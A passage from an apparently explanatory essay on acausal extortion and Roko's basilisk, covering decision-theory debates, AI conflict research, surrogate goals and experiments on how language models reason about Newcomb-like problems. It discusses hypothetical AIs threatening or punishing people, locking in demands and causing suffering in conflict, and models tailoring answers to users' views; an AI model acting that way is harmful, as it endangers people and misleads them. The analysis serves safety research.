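The person defending the advice replied that a logical decision theorist would swerve for a natural boulder, because her policy doesn't affect how many natural boulders there are, but not for one that somebody set rolling because they expected people to swerve. On this view, an agent that turns itself into a boulder for that reason is still making a threat. Another participant similarly argued that if an agent behaves like a rock for a single interaction but collects the benefits afterwards, or sends a rock on its behalf, the target should respond to whoever stands to gain.

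This reply settles what she should do only if she knows where the boulder came from. Otherwise, her policy has to treat natural and deliberate boulders alike, and she faces the problem of N and M again. If natural boulders are common enough relative to c / H, she should swerve, and a threatener then gains by disguising a threat as a boulder.

Disguising its motive helps a threatener less in the acausal case, because the target never sees the threatener and can only reason about what kinds of agents exist and why they behave as they do. If she infers that an agent made itself unresponsive in order to profit from people like her, she has found the motive it would have wanted to hide. An acausal threatener would do better to be one of the agents she expects to be unresponsive for other reasons, but it may be unable to become one after noticing the advantage.

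A policy of refusing extortion needs a way to tell extortion from other demands. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments does so to recover its money, so a homeowner who ignores its warnings is not resisting extortion. One LessWrong commenter understood Yudkowsky to say the same of robbers who would gain from killing farmers and taking their wheat. On this reading, if the robbers demand half the wheat instead, they are not making a threat in his sense, and the farmers give in. This matches Armstrong's condition that carrying out a threat must leave the threatener worse off than the default. But the condition could give a threatener a reason to make itself enjoy punishing those who refuse, so that its demands no longer count as extortion. One defender of the refusal policy tried to prevent this by counting an agent as a threatener if somebody gave it such preferences in order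 to influence the target, but this requires the target to know the agent's history.

### Whether it can be too late to refuse

Some people who fear the basilisk think they have missed their chance to refuse. They might have ignored the threat if they had committed to doing so before hearing of it, but now they cannot unlearn it. Horosphere compared this to crossing an event horizon, and worried that the basilisk had "got to me first" in logical time, meaning the order in which pieces of reasoning depend on one another rather than the order in which they occur.

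LessWrong users argued over the same question in 2010, when they discussed the baron and the countess. One held that whoever commits first wins. If the baron has already bound himself to tell unless the countess pays, her later vow not to pay is useless, because she expects him to tell anyway. Another replied that there is no "first" in such cases, because an agent's source code already determines how it will act in each situation, and making a commitment only reveals what was already true. A third proposed that whenever you wish you could go back and commit yourself to doing something, you should just do it. A baron who can read the code of a countess who follows this rule will see that blackmailing her is pointless.

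The logical decision theorist answers the worry about timing by saying that the threatener has to predict how the target will act once she understands the threat. An earlier vow would matter only if it changed what she does then, and she can refuse without having made one. If she refuses now, an accurate threatener will have predicted it.

The argument also suggests that anxious people are in a better position than they fear. In Roko's scenario, refusing means not helping the AI. Someone who spends months frightened of the basilisk has still refused if she doesn't help. An AI that predicts her correctly will see that threatening her gains it nothing. One 2010 commenter distinguished considering a strategy from being able to carry it out when the moment comes. That is a real difficulty for someone who plans to defy a blackmailer face to face, but refusing an acausal threat takes much less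 nerve because nobody arrives to demand compliance.

The timing worry is more serious for agents that follow other decision theories. The stock-trading EDT system could have protected itself by binding its later choice before the message arrived, but once it had read the message, paying was the correct choice under EDT. The logical decision theorist's answer should reassure a target only if she accepts that she should choose the policy that looked best before she learned of the threat.

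The threatener can use the same answer. A baron who wishes he had committed himself to carrying out his threat can also act as if he had, which brings back the game of Chicken. The answer shows that the target has not lost merely because she learned of the threat before deciding how to respond, but it does not show that the threatener will back down.

### Refusing a threat that already stands

Other philosophers doubt that refusal is rational once a threat exists. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal, published his criticisms in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines somebody who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Under functional decision theory, the person should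 refuse, because someone who doesn't pay would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant, since the person is being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

Schwarz further stipulates that the blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably but not perfectly, so even a committed refuser may receive the demand. The victim is also certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot discourage future blackmailers. Without that second stipulation, even causal decision theory could recommend refusing, to build a reputation for it.

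Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how reliably the blackmailer predicts who will pay. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, exposure is as bad for the victim as losing $10,000, and the blackmailer misjudges one person in a hundred. People who would refuse receive the demand 1% of the time and lose $100 on average. People who would pay receive it 99% of the time and lose 99 cents on average. Somebody who compares policies should therefore pay, as Schwarz recommends. Refusing does better only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one person in 10,000. The disagreement is thus about blackmailers more reliable than that, against whom refusers do better on average but a few are exposed because they wouldn't pay $1.

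Schwarz admits that his reaction is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. He gives more weight to a dispute about what "doing better" means. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count how rarely they receive it. Schwarz agrees that somebody designing an agent should take this into account, but which design does best still depends on the environment, since somebody might punish agents for following functional decision theory.

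He also raises a technical problem. In the blackmail case, functional decision theory favours refusing because of what happens when the victim never receives a demand and so never refuses. To evaluate an act this way, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have not explained how to work out what would follow from such a supposition. The claim that refusing leads to fewer threats relies on this kind of supposition whenever the threatener responds to the target's decision procedure rather than to her visible actions.

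Schwarz suggests building resistance to blackmail into an agent's preferences instead of designing a new decision theory. If the agent is proud enough that it would rather bring down the blackmailer than give in, refusing is its best act even under causal decision theory. A blackmailer who knows this has no reason to try, so such an agent would rarely face blackmail.

Schwarz's example is ordinary blackmail, though. A CDT agent pays the $1 because paying physically prevents the exposure. She has no reason to give in to a threatener that no signal can reach, so she needs neither pride nor a policy of refusing. Somebody who rejects functional decision theory for Schwarz's reasons and follows CDT is therefore safe from this kind of threat. Whether to refuse is mainly a question for agents that give weight to acausal connections.

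A future AI on Earth is a less clear case because, like Bob, it might later find evidence of what the target did. Even then, CDT would give the target a reason to comply only if she believed the AI follows another decision theory or had bound itself in advance.

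## The view that the danger begins with advanced AI

Many of the sceptical arguments depend on the fact that people know very little about distant superintelligences, can offer them almost nothing, and have no idea which of the many possible threats is most likely. An advanced AI might know far more and have far more to offer. This is why Wei Dai, who doubts that acausal extortion works on humans, still worries about what happens once advanced AI exists.

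### Why Dai is worried

Dai thinks the danger exists whether or not the AI shares human values. An aligned AI might even be an attractive target, because it cares about people, so a threat to torture simulated people could sway it, and because it may control the resources of a whole civilization. A misaligned AI that wants paperclips might care only about threats to paperclips, but it would have no reason to hesitate if complying meant making people suffer.

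Dai also thinks that fully understanding the problem requires answers to philosophical questions that humans probably won't settle soon without a superintelligence's help. To decide whether to give in, an AI needs a decision theory, a way of assigning probabilities to agents it cannot observe, and a view on how much events in other universes matter. Training it to share human values does not supply these, since most people have no settled opinion on any of them.

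He concludes that AI systems need philosophical competence that keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of just deferring to their users. A very capable AI that only deferred might give in to an imaginary threat because its user found the argument for doing so convincing.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from November 2025, places this worry among many problems in AI risk that he has tried to make clearer, including decision theory, the nature of philosophical reasoning, how bargaining interacts with uncertainty about logical facts, and the possibility of influencing universes far larger than ours. Acausal extortion is among the most obscure of these problems. A companion post, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that drawing attention to obscure problems is more important than working on them directly,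 because even if someone solves one, the solution is unlikely to reach a deployed AI while the people in charge don't understand what it is for.

In the discussion under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai says that pausing or stopping AI should be plan A, with better AI philosophy as part of plan B. He doubts that anyone can improve AI philosophy enough in time, and fears that making an AI look philosophically competent is much easier than making it competent. He also agrees with a commenter that trying to improve AI philosophy could backfire, because skills such as precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion would make AIs generally more capable.

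Dai returned to these questions in a June 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The topics included whether we must understand philosophical reasoning itself before we can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Extortion was not among the advertised topics, but Dai seems to see it as one example of the broader problem that an AI could be brilliant at science and still make terrible decisions about questions like this one.

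### How the sceptical arguments change

Not all of the sceptical arguments weaken when the target is an advanced AI:

| Argument | When the target is a person | When the target is an advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She cannot tell a real threat from a bluff | Weaker, if the AI can read or infer how the threatener decides |
| Cost | She can supply very little | Weaker, because the prize may be a civilization's resources |
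| Cancellation | She cannot tell which threats are likelier | Weaker, though other AIs may suppress threats |
| Refusal | Threateners may be unable to tell that she would refuse | Stronger against threateners that check, but not against those that refuse to look |

Advanced AI could greatly change the knowledge argument. Suppose an AI can inspect a threatener's source code, and that it recognizes 95% of real threats and mistakes 5% of bluffs for real ones. If it complies with 60% of the threats it believes are real, it gives in to 57% of real threats and 3% of bluffs. With B at 100 and K at 10, a threatener that carries out its threats gets 52.7 on average, while one that bluffs gets 3. In the earlier example, human targets gave in 30% of the time whether or not the threat was real, so threateners got 23 on average by carrying out their threats and 30 by bluffing.

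However, an AI needs access to source code to inspect it. Two AIs on the same planet could exchange code, but a threat that relies on such an exchange is an ordinary causal threat. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* similarly argues that AIs can cooperate by reading each other's code without following an acausal decision theory.

An AI considering a threatener in an unreachable region cannot read the threatener's code, so it has to infer from general principles which agents exist there and how they decide. It would presumably do this much better than a person, but it might still be unable to tell an agent that carries out its threats from one that bluffs. Even with the code, an agent with limited computing power may not be able to predict what a complicated program will do.

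The cost argument weakens mainly because the threatener could gain more. A threatener that pays $300 to model each candidate and lacks thirty bits of information about its target must examine about a billion candidates, so finding one real target costs about $322 billion. Nobody would spend that to extort $1,000, but spending it might be worthwhile to gain a share of an economy worth trillions.

Each doubling of the prize makes up for one more missing bit, so a prize a trillion times larger makes up for about forty. A trillion times more computing power makes up for about another forty. If the threatener is missing several hundred bits, Soares's objection still holds. Modelling a superintelligence may also take far more computation than modelling a person, unless the short arguments that Critch describes are good enough.

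Better knowledge also undermines cancellation. In the earlier example, A, which punishes refusals, had a one in a million chance of existing. The target refused because she could not tell whether the chance for B, which punishes compliance, was 0.5 or 1.5 in a million. With H at 10 million and c at 2, an AI that could find out would refuse if the chance was 1.5 in a million but comply if it was 0.5, so knowing more would make it vulnerable in the second case. But a powerful AI is also more likely than a human to belong to a society of agents that enforces norms against extortion, if one exists.

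### Whether abler agents are better at refusing

Sceptics can reply that greater ability also helps the target refuse. An AI might edit its own code so that it never gives in, and a threatener that modelled it accurately would know this. Baumann gives the reasoning in a footnote to *Research priorities for preventing threats*. If agents predict each other perfectly, no threat is ever carried out, because the threatener makes one only when it foresees that the target will give in.

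A commenter on Baumann's post pointed out that a threatener can get around this by committing to make the threat regardless of what the target has committed to. It can make this commitment credible by not reading the target's code. If the target commits to refusing in the same way, the two are back in the game of Chicken, even though either could have predicted the other. Better prediction therefore prevents threats from being carried out only if agents want to use it.

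The size of the demand also affects how well refusal works. As calculated earlier, a target should refuse if the share of threateners who ignore its policy is below c / H, a ratio that is tiny in stories like Roko's. But suppose a threatener demands half of everything an AI values and threatens a harm worth twice everything it values. The AI should then refuse unless more than a quarter of such threateners ignore its policy, which makes it hard to extort large concessions from an AI that reasons this way. A threatener that made the same threat but demanded only 1% would do better, because the AI should then refuse only if that share is below 0.5%.

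### What researchers on AI conflict study

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works on worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, once gave acausal reasoning a prominent place in its plans. In its 2020 research agenda, it asked how agents should handle non-causal dependence between their own decisions and others'. One illustration was a game that the researcher Caspar Oesterheld based on an example of Douglas Hofstadter's. Twenty players who cannot communicate each choose C or D. A player who chooses C gives each of the others $2, and a player who chooses D gets $5.

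As in the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, CDT recommends D, while EDT can recommend C if the players reason alike. Each player gets $38 if everyone chooses C and $5 if everyone chooses D. An EDT player should choose C if doing so raises her estimate of the chance that each of the others chooses C by more than about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, a rise of slightly more than 2.5 in a million would be enough.

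In a very large universe, even weak correlations with distant agents could matter more than anything an AI does locally. The agenda suggested that teaching AI systems to handle such problems correctly may be even more important than giving them the right goals. It mostly discussed cooperation, but mentioned that reasoning about distant agents might be dangerous. It also said that several difficulties had to be resolved before acausal trade could be considered a serious possibility.

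The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved towards other work. Its 2020 page *Priority areas* listed decision theory as a research area, but its *Research* page now calls that list outdated, while noting that several of the areas remain relevant. That page also lists a 2024 post that doubts whether cooperation with similar agents in distant places should guide humans and early AIs, and probably superintelligences too. The post suggests that agents' decisions may be much more strongly correlated with those of agents who share their values. If this applies to threats as well, an EDT target has less reason to give in to a distant agent whose values differ from its own.

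The Center's *Summer Update 2026* describes research on how language models acquire malicious or otherwise unwanted personas, and on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Neither line of research is about acausal threats.

In its April 2026 agenda for the second line, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of the conflicts it wants to prevent. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Each may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same.

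One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, which gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Suppose the target in the button example decides to care as much about a particular worthless coin being melted as about losing $10,000. If melting the coin costs the threatener $450 instead of $500, the threatener will prefer to threaten the coin. The target is just as likely to pay as before, so the threatener has no reason to change its demand. But if the target refuses, it loses only the coin, which it did not originally care about, and the threatener saves $50. An AI could give its successor this kind of preference.

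A surrogate goal might also deflect an acausal threat, but only if the threatener's model of the target is detailed enough to include that goal. The Center's agenda concerns AIs that can make commitments others can verify. It leaves a question about decision theory to future AI research assistants: which attitudes AIs might have, and how these would affect their willingness to adopt safe Pareto improvements.

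Baumann considers threats one of the most plausible ways that s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) could come about. *Research priorities for preventing threats* asks whether advanced AIs could commit themselves to executing threats, how to stop them, and when a commitment not to give in would work. It also asks whether threats made by humans or by AIs would do more harm, and how agents that follow CDT, EDT or updateless decision theory would differ in how often they make threats and how often they are targeted. The last question is as relevant to threats communicated directly as it is to acausal extortion.

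Some of Baumann's practical ideas, such as improving laws against extortion and checking for duress before allowing a transfer of money, would work only against ordinary threats. A court cannot punish an agent that no signal can reach, and a target can give in to such an agent without transferring anything, by using its own resources differently.

### Leaving the question to a successor

If humans cannot solve the philosophical problems, they might leave them to an aligned AI. A commenter on Dai's list wrote that "super-esoteric" problems, such as influencing vastly larger universes, don't need solutions before such an AI exists. The commenter also argued that the longer a problem goes without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the less likely it is to lead to one.

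In another exchange, a commenter was more optimistic than Dai about AI doing philosophy. The commenter suggested that aligned AIs could make many of the checks that keep science reliable much easier to carry out, and could apply them to philosophical questions too. The AIs could cross-examine one another, test their answers for consistency and make forecasts. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog considers it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AIs will be able to do good philosophy. The main difficulty is that people usually cannot verify answers to philosophical questions, so it is less clear how an AI could learn to find them.

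Leaving the question to a successor works only if nobody makes an irreversible mistake first. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, developers adopt a seemingly prudent rule that their AI may not change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wipes out humanity, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal that might have limited the damage. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone.

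A successor may also inherit the mistakes people hoped it would correct. The Center's agenda notes that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. An AI with a mistaken decision theory may never notice the mistake, because it judges its choices by that theory, whereas false beliefs about physics would lead it to make predictions that fail. If there is no single right way to do philosophy, developers cannot simply tell an AI to find the right answer, since its conclusions will depend partly on how they taught it to reason.

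These are good reasons to keep options open, but they apply less strongly to acausal threats than to threats from rivals on Earth. A distant agent that can't send messages can't set a deadline, as a rival might. To predict the AI accurately, the agent would have to foresee what the AI will do once it has thought the matter through, so the AI loses little by postponing its answer and could ignore all inferred threats in the meantime. The danger is greater if people or early AIs decide too soon that such threats deserve a response and build that conclusion into their successors.

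### The case for putting ordinary conflict first

One commenter in an online discussion of s-risks ranked acausal threats much higher, writing that the most important s-risk seemed to be "bad stuff happening from bad acausal dynamics". The commenter's example was an AI elsewhere in the multiverse blackmailing ours into torturing everyone. In that case the suffering comes from our AI's compliance, so refusing would protect people unless the threatener then did something comparable. Neither Baumann's priorities nor the Center's current agendas rank the risks this way.

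Another participant had thought a good deal about acausal cooperation and considered it extremely important in its own right, but could hardly see how it would change anyone's thinking about s-risks. They preferred to focus on ordinary causal conflict, which has happened countless times in history and is speculative only when applied to AIs. They also argued that good solutions would spread easily because any AI, aligned or not, would benefit from adopting them.

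Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from 2023, explains why ordinary conflict is a serious concern. AIs that fail to reach a compromise may cause suffering as a tactic, even if none of them wants it for its own sake. Such a conflict would leave all of them worse off, which gives them a reason to avoid it, but human states have the same reason and still go to war. One well-known cause of war is uncertainty about the other side, which can make a risky demand seem worthwhile. Aligning an AI with its users would not necessarily prevent such conflicts, because different users can want incompatible things. The guide mentions acausal reasoning only as a way for agents who make decisions similarly to cooperate.

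DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophe in ordinary conflict too. But in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he warns that overconfidence about this leads people to undervalue technical work on preventing conflict. Even if everyone regrets a conflict afterwards, an agent with extreme preferences or beliefs may think beforehand that the risk is worth taking.

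The case for prioritizing ordinary conflict seems strong. Two AIs on Earth can each establish that the other exists, state their demands and demonstrate their commitments, whereas an acausal threatener and its target must infer all of this. Much of the research would help with both problems, especially work on commitments and on when it is better to refuse a demand. It would help less with Dai's underlying worry, since an AI that bargains safely with its rivals could still be mistaken about what it owes agents it will never meet, or what it should fear from them.

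## Whether future AI systems would reason acausally at all

Anyone who ranks acausal threats against ordinary ones assumes that some AI systems will give weight to non-causal links. A threatener that can no longer causally influence its targets has no other reason to carry out its threat, and a target that no signal can reach has no other reason to comply. If advanced AI systems all followed causal decision theory or something close to it, these threats would fail however well the two sides could model each other.

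### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

The LessWrong user tailcalled gave Horosphere an argument against expecting acausal reasoning by default. An agent that starts with CDT ignores acausal considerations, but it can see that others will treat it better if they expect it to keep certain bargains, so it has a reason to become an agent that keeps them. Because it makes this change only for the effects the change can cause, it will honour only deals that begin after the change.

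LessWrong users call the resulting agent "son-of-CDT". Its deals are limited to decisions that the change can causally affect, which are only roughly the decisions made after it. Suppose a distant civilization will decide next century whether to give in to the AI, and no signal from the AI can arrive by then. That decision comes after the change but cannot respond to it, so son-of-CDT has no reason to punish a refusal. The argument therefore covers extortionists in unreachable regions as well as Roko's future AI.

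Horosphere suggested two ways an AI might come to reason acausally despite this argument. It might absorb timeless decision theory, one of the logical theories, before becoming superintelligent, and then have no reason to abandon it. Or a CDT system might realize that acausal blackmail would increase the proportion of possible worlds in which it exists. Tailcalled answered that learning about a theory does not mean adopting it, and that CDT doesn't consider possible worlds in this way. Horosphere then objected that the argument presupposes a causal standard of success, since acausal policies look useless only if an agent's goals have to concern a single copy of it, in one universe, at one time.

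Horosphere is right that the standard matters. Son-of-CDT is what a CDT agent would choose to become, and an agent that already followed a logical decision theory might consider it a poor choice. But an agent can have a wider goal without having a different decision theory. A CDT agent could care about its share of all possible worlds and still conclude that punishing people now would not change that share. It would see punishment as serving that goal only if it already counted the non-causal links that CDT ignores.

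Tailcalled accepted that a highly effective agent could reason acausally and approve of doing so, but argued that this happens only if somebody builds it in. This sceptical argument has a gap because it starts from an agent that follows CDT. A commenter on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* pointed out that whatever ends up adopting a decision theory probably had no clear commitment to CDT beforehand.

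### Whether competition favours acausal reasoners

Acausal reasoning might still spread if agents that used it did better. Its supporters often say that it "wins", since agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with more money. DiGiovanni, who is sympathetic to one-boxing, reluctantly accepted that this does not show that competition would select for acausal reasoning. A CDT agent that expects to meet a predictor can commit itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, and still collect the same million.

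DiGiovanni makes the same reply to an example from Nate Soares. Alice and Bob know that a market will offer one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Agreeing in advance to accept whichever trade comes is worth an average of $499,999.50 to each of them. Soares says that logical decision theorists would accept the trade even if they could not make a side deal. DiGiovanni answers that CDT agents could commit to the same policy beforehand. If Bob instead adopts a logical decision theory on the spot, somebody has to explain why his choice and Alice's are so closely linked that each determines the other. Using the same theory is not enough to link them, for the reasons DiGiovanni gives about bargaining.

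A commenter objected that a CDT agent that makes all these commitments has in effect become a logical decision theorist. But the two can act differently in counterfactual mugging. In this case, someone tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. A CDT agent that could commit to paying before she makes her prediction would do so, because the commitment is worth $4,950 on average. If it never had the chance to commit, and first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, it would refuse, because paying would only lose it $100. A logical decision theorist would still pay. DiGiovanni expects competition to favour agents whose dispositions lead observers to treat them better, and to work against agents that also pay when nobody could have responded to their disposition.

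The targets of acausal extortion, such as people in 2026 or a civilization beyond the reach of a future AI's signals, cannot observe what that AI is disposed to do. Punishing them would use resources without bringing in any that a competitor could see.

DiGiovanni concedes that a logical decision theory may be the simplest generalization of the commitments that do benefit an agent. An AI that learns from examples, and is rewarded thousands of times for keeping bargains that others could observe, might therefore learn the general rule and keep applying it where doing so leaves it worse off. Competition would remove the habit only if the disadvantage was significant, and an AI that already controlled most of the world's resources might face no competition.

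### An offer that takes money from CDT agents

Selection could also work against plain CDT if other agents found ways to exploit it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes one such exploit, the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both she and the buyer know this.

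Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 25% chance of containing money, so it is worth $0.75 on average. The buyer loses $0.25 on average, so EDT recommends buying nothing.

CDT treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box contains $3, and if she predicted no purchase, both do. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box must have a probability of 50% or more. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50, which is at least $0.50 more than its price, so CDT recommends buying it. After paying, the buyer agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

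In an extended version, the seller comes by on Monday and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20, a certain loss it could have avoided by declining both offers.

The seller can profit even if her predictions are right only 60% of the time, by putting $2.25 in the box instead of $3. The CDT buyer values the better box at $1.125 or more and buys it, and the seller makes $0.10 on average. A buyer could escape by being completely unpredictable, but a program whose source code the seller has read would need a source of randomness she cannot foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe variants that work against some buyers who can toss a coin.

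Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It gives an AI that follows CDT a practical reason to change how it decides, because anyone who can predict the AI moderately well can profit by making the offer. It is a weaker reason to expect the AI to reason acausally, because other changes would also protect it. An agent that saw such sellers coming could commit to buying nothing before they made their predictions, as son-of-CDT would. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another repair, in which the agent considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst. For each box, there is a distribution under which that box is probably empty, so the agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as orthodox CDT does.

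Exploitation can also be a reason not to adopt evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT avoids the Adversarial Offer but loses money in the stock-trading example, and an agent that abandoned causal decision theory to protect its money would have to avoid that loss too.

### What training rewards

Developers usually train AI systems without choosing a decision theory for them. The training often uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyses what reinforcement learning does when the environment responds to the agent's general policy as well as to its individual acts. It studies agents that learn a value for each action and come to favour the one with the highest value.

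In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Taking one box then brings in 10p on average, and taking both brings in 10p + 5. Whatever p is, two-boxing looks better by 5. But the agent's average reward over all its choices is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when it always takes one box. An agent that tries both actions often enough learns that two-boxing pays 5 more. As it acts on this, p falls, and its average reward drops from as much as 10 towards 5.

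Bell and colleagues proved a more general result. If such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates of each action's value become accurate, the policy is "ratifiable", meaning that every action the agent takes is the best one available, given that it follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. In some other problems, the agent may never settle on a policy. The result also depends on exploration. An agent that always took one box and stopped trying the alternative might never find out that two-boxing pays more, and could keep taking one box.

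The theorem concerns behaviour in a particular training environment and doesn't show how a language model would reason elsewhere. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment, tested whether the effect spreads. It used Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, and 32 short scenarios in which the model faces another instance of itself that has read the same text. In one, two market stallholders must each decide whether to hold or cut their price. Cooperating amounts to giving up one point so that the other player gains two.

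For each scenario, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average result against the others in its group. They then reinforced the answers that beat the group's average. If 90% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.8 points and a defector 1.8, while the group averages 0.9. Training therefore favours defectors, even though everyone scores zero once all defect. Early in training, Kimi's reasoning on the market-stall scenario went back and forth at length before it held its price, on the grounds that its twin would reason identically. After 70 rounds, training had converged on defection.

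The change also appeared in the model's answers to abstract questions, although none of the training scenarios had mentioned decision theory. The trained model answered "CDT" 3.4 times as often as before when asked for the correct decision theory in 1,000 samples. On 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

Training would favour cooperation if both players received their combined score, because two cooperators would each get 2, players in a mixed pair 1 and two defectors 0. Selecting whole models by how well they do against their own copies should also favour cooperators. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to build learners that evaluate whole policies directly, and tests one on simple Newcomb-like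 problems.

Commenters on the Kimi experiment disagreed about which kind of training AI companies will choose. One thought companies had large commercial incentives to make their AIs coordinate well. Another replied that son-of-CDT would satisfy those incentives, which would give companies no reason to care how an AI thinks about agents it will never deal with. The first answered that training a model not to defect against its copies would probably push it towards EDT or the logical theories, since those are the alternatives to CDT in its training data. The experiment gives this some support, because its model also generalized from a narrow behaviour to a whole theory. But its training scenarios closely followed a textbook problem, and commercial training would probably have a weaker and less consistent effect.

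### What language models say they would do

In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (June 2025), jacktlab asked nine language models whether they would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. All nine chose one box, although a model from Mistral did so only when told that it had to choose. Most academic decision theorists favour two boxes, by 73% to 20% in a 2020 survey of philosophers. LessWrong's users preferred one box by 63% to 7% in 2013, and the models were presumably trained on a lot of text from LessWrong, which may help explain their answers.

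*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, from early 2026, repeated the test on newer models and added the Smoking Lesion. In this problem, a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking is harmless. CDT and functional decision theory recommend smoking, while a simple version of EDT recommends abstaining because smoking is evidence of the condition. The models chose to take one box and to smoke. These choices fit functional decision theory, but they also fit a more careful EDT agent that has already noticed its liking for cigarettes and so learns nothing more about its condition from smoking.

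The most systematic evidence comes from DTBench, a benchmark written mostly by Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers and measure how well a model reasons about Newcomb-like problems, and another 130 probe the model's attitudes. Oesterheld and colleagues reported in December 2024 that more capable models, and models that reasoned better about these problems, were more likely to take one box. The trend has continued. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, each named functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

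Scores on the attitude questions need care because some of the questions do not really measure agreement with a decision theory. The researcher Emery Cooper reviewed the answers on which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, did not fully side with EDT, and 16 were to questions of this kind. In one, quoted in a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT might easily answer the same way. Of the other 17 answers, 13 were to questions on which EDT and functional decision theory agree, so a preference for functional decision theory does not explain them.

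The most heavily trained models reject CDT, which may seem odd if reinforcement learning favours it. One of DTBench's developers took this as a sign that AI companies are not yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. Another commenter suspected that the models' answers are tailored to the user's likely views, since people who bring up functional decision theory usually like it. Kimi's answers depend on the wording. After training, it agreed in 18 cases out of 20 that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before. Asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no all 20 times, before and after training.

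### From endorsing one box to acting on a threat

These results count against the idea that advanced AI systems will simply turn out to be CDT agents. They are much weaker evidence that such systems would make acausal threats or give in to them. The theories differ a good deal on both points:

| If the AI follows | Would it punish a refusal it can no longer influence? | Would it give in to a threatener that no signal can reach? |
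|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No |
| Son-of-CDT | Only if the target could have responded to its change | No |
| EDT | Only if punishing is further evidence of compliance | Possibly, if its choice is strong enough evidence |
| A logical decision theory | Possibly, if the policy pays | Supporters say no, but others dispute it |

The models favour functional decision theory, which its founders say resists extortion. A model that sincerely endorsed it might be a poor target, but it could still make threats if it thought enough targets would comply. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem also involves no threat. The agent gives up $1,000 because the problem stipulates a reliable predictor, whereas the target of an acausal threat has to infer everything about the other party.

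jacktlab raises a further difficulty. Someone facing a less reliable predictor does best to praise one-boxing and then take both boxes, so a model's testimony may not reveal what it would do. In that writer's early trials, models also cooperated with a twin less readily than they took one box, though the two problems have almost the same structure. A model that reasoned consistently from a theory should treat them alike.

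Even an AI that really followed EDT might find that its choices were weak evidence about anyone else's. A calculation in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows how much depends on what an AI knows about itself. Its twin cooperates with the same probability as it does, but the AI may be unsure what that probability is:

- If it thinks it is the kind of model that either always cooperates or always defects, its choice reveals its twin's. Cooperating is worth 1 point and defecting 0, so it should cooperate.
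- If it considers every probability equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate for the twin to two in three, and defecting lowers it to one in three. Cooperating is worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, and defecting 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so it should defect.
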